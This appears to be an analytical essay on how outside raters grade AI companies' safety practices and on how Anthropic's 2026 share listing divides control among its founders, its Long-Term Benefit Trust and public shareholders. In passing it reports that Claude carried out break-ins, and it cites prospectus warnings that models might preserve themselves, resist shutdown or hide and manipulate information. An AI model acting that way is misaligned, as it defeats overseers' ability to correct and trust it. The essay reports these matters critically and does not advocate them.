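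Amazon had described several rounds of red-teaming on safety, security, privacy, accuracy and fairness. Wang and colleagues did not give it the point because they found no evidence that it had tested for self-copying or the effects of tool use. They recorded that Anthropic had described red-teaming on national security, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and on trust and safety. That note does not mention self-copying or tool use either. Under a different question, they credited Anthropic with publishing test results on models' ability to replicate themselves, but such capability tests are not necessarily red-teaming.

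Anthropic may well have earned the point, since the researchers may have relied on documents that their short note leaves out. But a stricter scorer could have withheld it, leaving Anthropic tied with Google, and a more generous one could have accepted Amazon's general testing as enough. The final percentage doesn't show that scoring required such judgments.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies twice a year. For the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven specialists in AI and its governance graded nine companies. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains until 3 June 2026, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered.

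Reviewers gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores, using a scale from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. Reviewers were supposed to apply an absolute standard instead of ranking the companies against one another, so all nine could have done well.

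| Domain | Anthropic, December 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, July 2026 | Google DeepMind, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | B | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | C+ | B− | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | C+ | B− | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B− | B | C | C− |
| Information sharing | A− | B+ | B− | B− |
| Overall score | 2.67 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 |

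Meta came fourth with 1.32, and the other five companies scored below 1. The top three scores had hardly changed since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), although a 0.03 drop lowered OpenAI's overall grade from C+ to C. Meta's score rose from 1.10, while the score of Elon Musk's xAI fell from 1.17 to 0.65.

Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose between the two editions, although the company had withdrawn its promise to pause in the meantime. One reviewer wrote that the withdrawal had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute urged Anthropic to reverse it. But the grade also covers how a company identifies risks and who is responsible for managing them, and reviewers thought Anthropic's framework was the most detailed. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the withdrawal affected the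 overall grade.

Reviewers may have judged Anthropic more strictly than its rivals on military work. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all moved away from earlier bans on military use, but the panel explicitly weighed this only in Anthropic's case. It criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an attack on a school in Minab during the American campaign against Iran. When an interviewer asked Dario Amodei about a strike on a school that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used Claude. He maintained that the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

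### Ratings of the safety frameworks

SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates AI companies' policies on catastrophic risk. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), a score of 0% means that a framework does not mention a practice, and 100% means that the company carries it out in an exemplary way. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed a set of safety commitments, and twelve companies later published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed these twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria.

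In SaferAI's July 2025 ratings, Anthropic scored highest, at 35%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, Meta at 22%, Google DeepMind at 20% and xAI at 18%. SaferAI rated none of them better than "weak". These ratings date from before Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause.

A framework consists largely of promises, so SaferAI's marks depend heavily on how good those promises are. Its founder, Siméon Campos, said that Google scored low, despite doing some good safety research, because its policies contained few solid commitments. A company could therefore raise its mark by rewriting its policy, before anyone knew whether it would comply. However, Wagner, Lutz and Weitz found that audiences can be kinder to vague promises than to specific ones, which gives companies a reason to be vague, and the ratings weaken that incentive by giving vague promises little credit.

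### What a lead over competitors is worth

Anthropic's lead on the AI Safety Index supports its claim to be more careful than its competitors, but how strongly depends on which company would otherwise take its place. It scored 2.01 points above xAI but only 0.38 above OpenAI. Most of its lead over OpenAI came from governance, current harms and information sharing. OpenAI did slightly better in risk assessment, and both companies got a D+ in existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic gives the danger from such AI as its reason for existing, but reviewers found no explicit strategy at either company, and several described both as racing towards recursive self-improvement.

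The low marks are evidence about whether Anthropic is careful enough to justify building the technology, which can't be judged from its lead over other companies. No rating can settle this, because nobody knows how to convert a grade into a probability of catastrophe. But a D+ for the best companies means reviewers think none of them has an adequate plan. Anthropic could reply that this is why careful companies need to do the research, but that gives the public no reason to feel safer.

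The three ratings also overlap, so Anthropic's consistently high position is weaker evidence than it would be if the ratings were independent. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of SaferAI's evidence to assess the frameworks, though the institute's own panel decided the grades. All three groups relied heavily on publications from the same companies.

### What raters cannot see

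The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are true. When it stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, even Anthropic did not yet know about Claude's break-ins. Finding them required searching the company's internal records, which a rater working from public documents could not have done.

Raters who depend on publications may also reward a company for disclosing its conduct more than for the conduct itself. In the AI Safety Index, information sharing counts for as much as existential safety. Based on the printed letter grades, Anthropic leads OpenAI by about 0.4 points with or without the information sharing domain. This only partly tests whether disclosure explains the lead, because in other domains reviewers also graded companies on how openly they described their safety tests and whistleblowing policies.

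Wang and colleagues credited companies for constructive steps even when their other conduct contradicted those steps. For example, they gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, while noting that encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. This rule made the scoring consistent, but it means that a point does not show that a company kept its promise overall.

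Rubrics may also resemble what the best-rated companies already do. Anthropic's scaling policy came before its rivals' versions, so a rubric for such documents may suit it. In the White House study, companies could earn credit for sharing information by belonging to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. The six members in the study averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies, but membership was worth at most two points out of 30, so it explains little of that gap. SaferAI's 35% score for Anthropic fits this objection less well, because a rubric modelled on Anthropic's framework would presumably have given it a higher score.

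Some raters have political commitments. The Future of Life Institute's website advertises its multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation beside *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*, a release about an earlier edition of the index. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and another is whether it answered the institute's own survey. The panel includes the president of Encode, the group whose lawyer, Nathan Calvin, challenged Amodei over Anthropic's choices. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. These political commitments would tend to lower the whole industry's grades, so they give more reason to doubt Anthropic's low grade than its first-place ranking.

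### Companies that mark their own work

Without outside raters, companies would write their own standards, decide when to change them and report on whether they had met them. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of governing AI, from the oversight of sentencing software in American courts to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. Rost classes the commitments as self-governance and considers them the weakest of the six designs.

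Rost uses Bovens's definition of accountability as one test. The US Food and Drug Administration passes it for medical devices that use AI, because it can order recalls and take a device off the market. A rater can give Anthropic a bad grade for missing a voluntary pledge, but cannot stop it from training or selling a model. Rost devised the framework and applied it alone, and concedes that others might judge borderline cases differently. Rost also allows that the commitments may be weak because the companies designed them that way, and not because advanced AI is hard to oversee. That would make the companies more responsible for the weakness.

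Wang and colleagues praised Anthropic for publishing a page that matched its commitments to its actions, and recommended that other companies do the same. The version of Anthropic's Transparency Hub updated on 23 July 2026 arranges the company's actions by subject and lists the related pledges under each.

But Anthropic chooses what to include. It writes that it updated its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 "to reflect our current understanding of AI", without mentioning there that the update removed the promise to pause. It also describes its Risk Reports as subject to review by independent outsiders, although the policy requires this only in limited circumstances. The Future of Life Institute, as an outside rater, had no reason to omit the removal of the promise, and it put restoring it at the top of its recommendations to the company.

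### Whether ratings change what companies do

The Future of Life Institute hopes that making companies' safety practices visible and comparable will put pressure on their reputations. There is some evidence that this has changed what they disclose. Meta and Google DeepMind, for instance, used the institute's survey to share details of their whistleblowing policies. But a bad grade is less of a threat to a company that has never relied on a reputation for safety. xAI answered the survey for earlier editions but not in 2026, and fell from fourth place to seventh.

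Changes in conduct are harder to find. Several companies published fuller safety frameworks before the July 2026 edition, but the institute links this to approaching legal deadlines in Europe and the United States. It also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened earlier promises to pause. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios took this to suggest that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. Three months after the institute urged Anthropic to restore its promise, Amodei was still defending the withdrawal as necessary for flexibility.

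Anthropic moved towards meeting one of the panel's demands. A reviewer had complained that it had no independent audit, and in October it let METR embed evaluators in the company. But that summer's agent incidents were a more likely reason for the change than the panel's grade.

Ratings may have more effect through the people who use them. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study of an older index, which scored technology and telecommunications companies on respect for their users' rights. The study, based on interviews with representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, found that the index had given campaigners clear and newsworthy information. An engineer choosing an employer or a legislator drafting a bill could use the AI ratings in the same way. However, there seem to be no reports of a frontier developer delaying or changing a model because of its rating.

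## Anthropic's stock market listing and who controls the company

Anthropic's directors can dismiss people who work there, unlike the raters who grade the company. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it had to explain in its prospectus who chooses those directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, and the seven co-founders control just over half of the votes on most matters. People who bought shares in the offering cannot outvote the Trust or the co-founders.

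### Five classes of stock

Anthropic divided its stock into five classes, which separate the right to vote from the right to profit.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, most earlier investors, founders and staff | One per share; 49.9% of general votes altogether | Yes |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of general votes | No |
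| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

General votes decide shareholders' proposals and elect the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Each of the seven continuing founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four of them can control 50.1% of general votes.

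The founders hold more than 50.1% of the vote because they also own Class A stock. According to a second Financial Express article, each has 1.6% of the total vote through their own shares after the offering. If all seven vote together, they have 50.1% + 7 × 1.6%, or about 61%. Yet they own only about an eighth of the company, based on the 13.2 billion shares counted in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* explains that the 50.1% doesn't depend on the founders' financial stake, so selling shares does not reduce it, and that issuing more stock will not dilute it.

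### The Trust and its limits

Anthropic created the Trust in 2023 and planned for its power to grow over time, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the outside lawyers who drafted the arrangement. The Trust elected one of Anthropic's five directors that December, TheWrap reported in *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*.

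The Trust is meant to have five members, with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Under the rules Anthropic announced in 2023, they serve one-year terms. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs it. Paul Christiano, now a director of the OpenAI Foundation, was an early trustee. The trustees elect their own successors, which helps them stay independent of the founders, but the public can't vote out a trustee who pays too little attention. Mowshowitz expects the trustees to be good at ordinary corporate governance but doubts that the Trust is equipped to oversee AI safety.

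Anthropic also left stockholders a way round the Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post from the blog AI Lab Watch, noted that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it on terms the company had not published, and that Anthropic had never shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In June 2026 Fortune (2026) described a paper that nevertheless preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's. The paper identified one key difference, which is that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can terminate the arrangement. A written escape clause has some merit, because investors who know how to end a failing arrangement have less need for the kind of pressure that Microsoft put on OpenAI's board in 2023.

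If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, the people who can overrule it are mostly those it exists to check. The Trust could still restrain a single founder, or founders who had lost the staff's support. It would be much less able to restrain founders whom the staff backed, as OpenAI's staff backed Sam Altman within three days of his dismissal.

Once most of the founders have left and the Class F share no longer exists, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard. If one group comes up for election each year, a hostile buyer could replace only about a third of the elected directors at any annual meeting. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once the founders no longer hold this control. The prospectus also covers the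 possibility that the Trust loses its Class T stock to someone with no commitment to the mission. Directors would still have to follow the company's rules on public benefit, but the new holder could presumably choose directors who interpreted them loosely.

### The safety committee and the "controlled company"

Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have a majority of independent directors, and to put independent directors in charge of nominations and executive pay. It exempts controlled companies, in which one person or group holds more than half of the votes for directors. Anthropic qualifies because the Trust elects most of its board. It has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on its nominating and governance committee, which in most companies proposes new directors. The Trust was meant to make the board more independent, but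 its power to elect directors also allows her to serve on a committee that Nasdaq's rules would otherwise bar her from.

The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members at the time of the filing were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House. Both have experience of large organisations, but neither made his career in AI. Directors, unlike the trustees, may hold a financial stake in the company. Financial Express reports that Liddell proposed to buy $3 million of stock in the offering, and that a charitable fund set up by Reed Hastings, the lead independent director, was interested in buying up to $300 million. Investors usually like directors to own shares, but a safety committee member who owns them has a financial reason to hope that an expensive delay he may have to recommend won't be needed.

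### Who could remove the chief executive

In 2023 an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap that the Trust "could not remove the CEO or President". NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* draws the same conclusion from the prospectus. The board selects and oversees the chief executive, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains, so the trustees would have to act through the directors they elect.

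Suppose that in 2027 the trustees conclude that Dario Amodei misled them about a safety test. For simplicity, assume that the Trust elects four of the board's seven directors and that the other three include Dario and Daniela Amodei.

| Step | Who can take it | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Vote to dismiss him as chief executive | Four of the seven directors | Any one of the Trust's four directors, if the other three support him |
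| Replace a director who refuses | The trustees | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |
| Vote again with the new director | Four of the seven directors | Staff who threaten to leave |
| Remove him from the board as well | Holders of a majority of general votes | Four of the seven founders |

The Trust's directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders, so they do not have to do what the trustees ask. In this example, a single director loyal to Amodei could block his dismissal until the trustees replaced that director, and the delay would give Amodei time to rally staff and investors. Even if he were dismissed, Amodei could remain a director as long as four founders wanted him there. The public shareholders could neither bring about nor prevent any of these steps.

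The founders could not dismiss him on their own either. Four of them could vote the Class F share to remove him from the board, but they would need the support of some of the Trust's directors to end his employment.

TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that after the crisis at OpenAI, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured worried investors and customers that the same thing could not happen at his company. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, was less sure. When TheWrap asked her whether it could happen there, she said, "Yes, I think we could" see it. Sufficiently determined trustees could probably complete the legal steps, which are clearer than they first look. But OpenAI's directors also had the legal power they needed, and they failed because the staff would not accept the result.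 Anthropic's trustees would face the same problem in a company of more than 5,000 people, most of whom would lose money if the share price fell.

### What shareholders can enforce

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose. In its 2021 charter, that purpose was to develop AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Willison (2026) found that later versions referred to humanity's long-term benefit. Both wordings include developing advanced AI, so a shareholder who sued to make Anthropic stop this work would be asking the directors to give up part of the purpose they are supposed to pursue.

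Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance. Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law requires them to own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares. For a company listed on a national exchange, the threshold is the lower of 2% and shares worth $2 million. At the offer price of $83,

$2,000,000 ÷ $83 = 24,096.4, or 24,097 whole shares.

The listing made the threshold far easier to meet. Two per cent of Anthropic would be about 264 million shares, worth nearly $22 billion, but the threshold is now about $2 million of stock, which a hundred people with about $20,000 each could reach. Because the threshold is in dollars, the number of shares needed falls as the price rises. At the $121.04 that the stock reached on 3 December, 16,524 shares were enough.

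Winning a suit would be much harder than qualifying to bring one. Delaware law protects directors' decisions about how to balance shareholders' financial interests against other interests if the directors were informed, had no personal interest in the decision, and at least some people of ordinary, sound judgement would have approved it. Directors who read a Risk Report, discussed it and voted to release a model would usually pass that test even if the decision turned out badly. A suit is more likely to succeed if directors never considered the danger or had a personal stake in the outcome. Shareholders can also ask to inspect certain company records, and the company must report to them at least every two years on how it has promoted its purpose.

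Investors who think Anthropic is too cautious have the same right. One who lost money because of a training delay could argue that directors had given too much weight to the public and too little to stockholders. People outside the company who fear its models have no such claim, since Delaware directors owe the general public no duty under these provisions. By contrast, attorneys general could act for the public in OpenAI's case because a charity controls the business. A Californian or a German harmed by a model could still sue Anthropic under other laws, but would have to show an injury and could not ask a court to enforce the mission.

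### The case for and against founder control

Anthropic argues that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", in a passage quoted by The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The company warned buyers of its shares that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests in the short, medium or long term. Under this structure, if directors delay a model for six months and the shares halve, angry investors cannot replace the founders, and a competitor cannot buy up the stock and cancel the delay. The warning also gives shareholders less reason to complain if the company sacrifices profit.

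Seven founders share this control, whereas Elon Musk dominates SpaceX alone. That is an advantage, since four of them would have to agree before the Class F share could be used. But the seven have worked together for years, two are brother and sister, and at least five hold senior jobs under Dario Amodei. In Bovens's terms, they are a weak forum for judging him, because they would be judging their boss and decisions they may have helped him make.

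Protection from shareholders also removes some criticism that the company might need. Meta's founder has voting control too, and The Straits Times reports that Meta spent years resisting shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over the same issue. Shareholders are often right about such dangers because they end up paying for them.

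Founder control therefore helps most when the founders are wise and investors are short-sighted, and does the most harm when the reverse is true. By claiming to be more responsible than its competitors, the company asks the public to assume that its founders are the wise party. The founders then decide, on most questions put to a shareholder vote, whether the company is living up to that claim. The Trust is the main exception to their control, so the terms on which they can overrule it matter more than the 50.1%.

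Voting control also does not free the company from its contracts. 24 Chasa, a Bulgarian newspaper relaying Reuters, reported that the October filing disclosed commitments of at least $518 billion for computing over ten years. About 80% of this was under contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel, or for capacity it must pay for even if unused. The November amendment put Anthropic's total contractual obligations at $895.4 billion, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. Mowshowitz reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, and at that rate the obligations equal more than 13 years of revenue. A founder who wanted to stop training for a year could ignore the shareholders, but the company would still owe its computing bills, which the money raised in the offering would help to pay for a while.

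### Risk in the prospectus and in public

Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* quotes the prospectus as referring to AI's "catastrophic existential risks to humanity". According to 24 Chasa, Anthropic also warned that under certain conditions advanced models might act to preserve themselves, resist being shut down, or hide and manipulate information. Few companies have given similar warnings about their own product while seeking investors.

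The founders have been blunter outside the prospectus. In September, Amodei warned that a swarm of agents might soon be able to take over the internet. Mowshowitz complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats getting models to behave well as routine engineering, and plays down Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. He thinks the company wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business.

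The larger difference concerns recursive self-improvement. Amodei wants the law to slow it down, but by Mowshowitz's account it is the core of the business plan in the prospectus. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic will accept limits that bind every company but intends to move as fast as its rivals until those limits exist. Investors should then treat the law Amodei wants as a threat to the business plan. Legislators should also note that Anthropic told its investors it needs recursive self-improvement, which Amodei calls dangerous.

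A false statement in a prospectus is riskier for a company than one in an essay. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the registration statement was wrong about something important or was misleading because it left out a fact. They don't have to prove that Anthropic meant to deceive them. Directors, underwriters and the executives who signed it are also liable unless they can show that they took reasonable care in checking it. Investors misled by an essay can sue too, but they generally have to prove that its author knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. In August Anthropic gave Congress an explanation of Claude's break-ins that it withdrew 16 days later. A similar mistake in the prospectus could have cost the company a lot of money.

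The law limits what buyers can recover to roughly the amount by which the shares have fallen below the offering price. When the shares closed at $73.85 on 25 November, buyers of all 980 million shares could have claimed at most $9.15 a share, or about $9 billion, and Anthropic could have reduced this by showing that the fall had other causes. At $121 a share, they would have had no loss to claim.

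Under Section 11, a company can be liable for hiding a danger, but seldom for exaggerating one. Lawyers therefore tend to list every risk they can think of, so a warning in a prospectus is weaker evidence than it seems that the company believes it. Yet Amodei's essays are more alarming than Anthropic's prospectus, even though the company had a legal reason to be gloomy there. He may exaggerate when he writes for the public. Or Anthropic may have softened the prospectus because it had shares to sell and knew that nobody would be left to sue if humanity went extinct. The law works better for smaller, more definite facts that a court could check, such as a training delay or a break-in.

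### Officials who could ask questions

The Securities and Exchange Commission had more power than any other outsider to make Anthropic explain itself before the listing, because the company could not sell shares until its registration took effect. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on 1 June and amended it five times before publishing it. The National Law Review explains that when the Commission's staff review a draft, they can ask the company to support its claims about the business or say more about its risks and contracts. A table of contractual obligations stayed blank through all five amendments and the first public version, until Anthropic filled it in on 2 November.

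The Securities and Exchange Commission checks only whether a company has told buyers what they need to know. It cannot block an offering because the business is dangerous, and the cover of every prospectus must state that the Commission has neither approved nor disapproved of the shares.

Senator Elizabeth Warren raised the wider question of harm to the public in her October letter to Amodei, but as a member of the minority party she could not compel him to answer, and the sale went ahead within weeks. State officials also had little formal power over the offering. Since 1996, federal law has prevented states from requiring separate registration of shares listed on a national exchange, although they can still investigate fraud. Officials who manage public pension funds can also question the company as shareholders, but they get the same few votes per dollar as everybody else.

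### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November, the day Anthropic set its share price, a group of its critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such systems could concentrate power and escape human control. They also said it used "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

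Anthropic's own prospectus supports the first charge, at least the part about what the company is doing. The charge that it quietly weakened its pledges is partly right. Anthropic did weaken them, but it announced the end of its promise to pause on the day the change took effect. "Quietly" better describes what it did in May, when it raised its threshold for biological and chemical weapons with little explanation. The charge about lobbying fits the clause in Anthropic's draft bill that would have overridden state laws, but leaves out the company's support for California's SB 53. The signatories also accused Anthropic of a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good", but their statement offers no evidence for this claim about its motives.

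About 90 people had signed it, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the legal scholars Laurence Tribe and Lawrence Lessig, and the Fields Medal-winning mathematicians Peter Scholze and James Maynard. Most have no special knowledge of Anthropic. The economist Oliver Hart has more relevant expertise, since he won a Nobel prize for work on who should control a company when contracts cannot cover every situation.

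Some of the signatories want opposite things. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the leaders of PauseAI want to halt the development of superintelligence, while Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, is a founder of a movement to speed AI up. Both sides think Anthropic's claim to be responsible is false, the first because it thinks the company isn't nearly careful enough and the second because it thinks the company's warnings are a bid for influence. Their differences make it harder to dismiss the statement as the work of one faction, but they also mean the signatories don't agree on what Anthropic should do instead.

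Several signatories have other interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, Anthropic's competitor, and now runs another AI company. Dan Hendrycks has advised xAI and directs the Center for AI Safety, which owns the contact addresses on the statement's website. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre lead the Future of Life Institute, whose index had ranked Anthropic first four months earlier. Their signing was consistent with that ranking, since the index had given even the best companies low marks.

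The statement singles out the company with the best record in such ratings, which might lead readers to think its rivals are safer. The signatories say they chose Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company" and profits from that reputation. This is the argument for holding a company to a higher standard once it claims to be responsible. It justifies criticising Anthropic on the basis of its promises, but buyers and employees comparing companies also need to know that xAI promised less and did worse.

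Amodei argues that a careful company can lower the total risk, a point he repeated in the essay he published twelve days later. This is the best available answer to the charge that Anthropic is racing. It responds to people who say Anthropic should not be building the technology, but it does not address the complaint that the company overstates how careful it is.

### The price

Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 range it had offered, and enlarged the offering by about a fifth, to 980 million shares. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz's *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* reports that orders came to nearly seven times the shares on offer. The company raised a record $107.3 billion, including $26 billion of stock placed privately with companies such as Google, Microsoft and AMD. Each founder sold about $280 million of shares and kept nearly $20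 billion worth.

Investors were willing to buy shares in a company they could not control, after reading that it might put its mission before their profits. Their opinion of the structure is harder to judge. Nobody can observe the price of an otherwise identical Anthropic with one vote per share, so it is unclear whether the founders' control lowered the price, raised it or made no difference. The number of orders also overstates demand, because investors who expect to receive only part of what they ask for tend to ask for more. Some of the largest buyers had other reasons to invest. Nvidia, for example, was due to take $10 billion of the private placement, and it sells chips to Anthropic.

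Freedom Bunker puts Anthropic's valuation at about $1.1 trillion for existing shares, or $1.5 trillion including employees' options and stock set aside for future awards. Both figures reflect what buyers expect Anthropic to earn, and buyers could expect high earnings whether they believed its claim to be careful, considered it good marketing, or ignored it. The share price is also a poor guide to the worst dangers. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, however much harm the company does to others, and they have no reason to pay less for a stock because of a catastrophe that would leave no market to sell it in.
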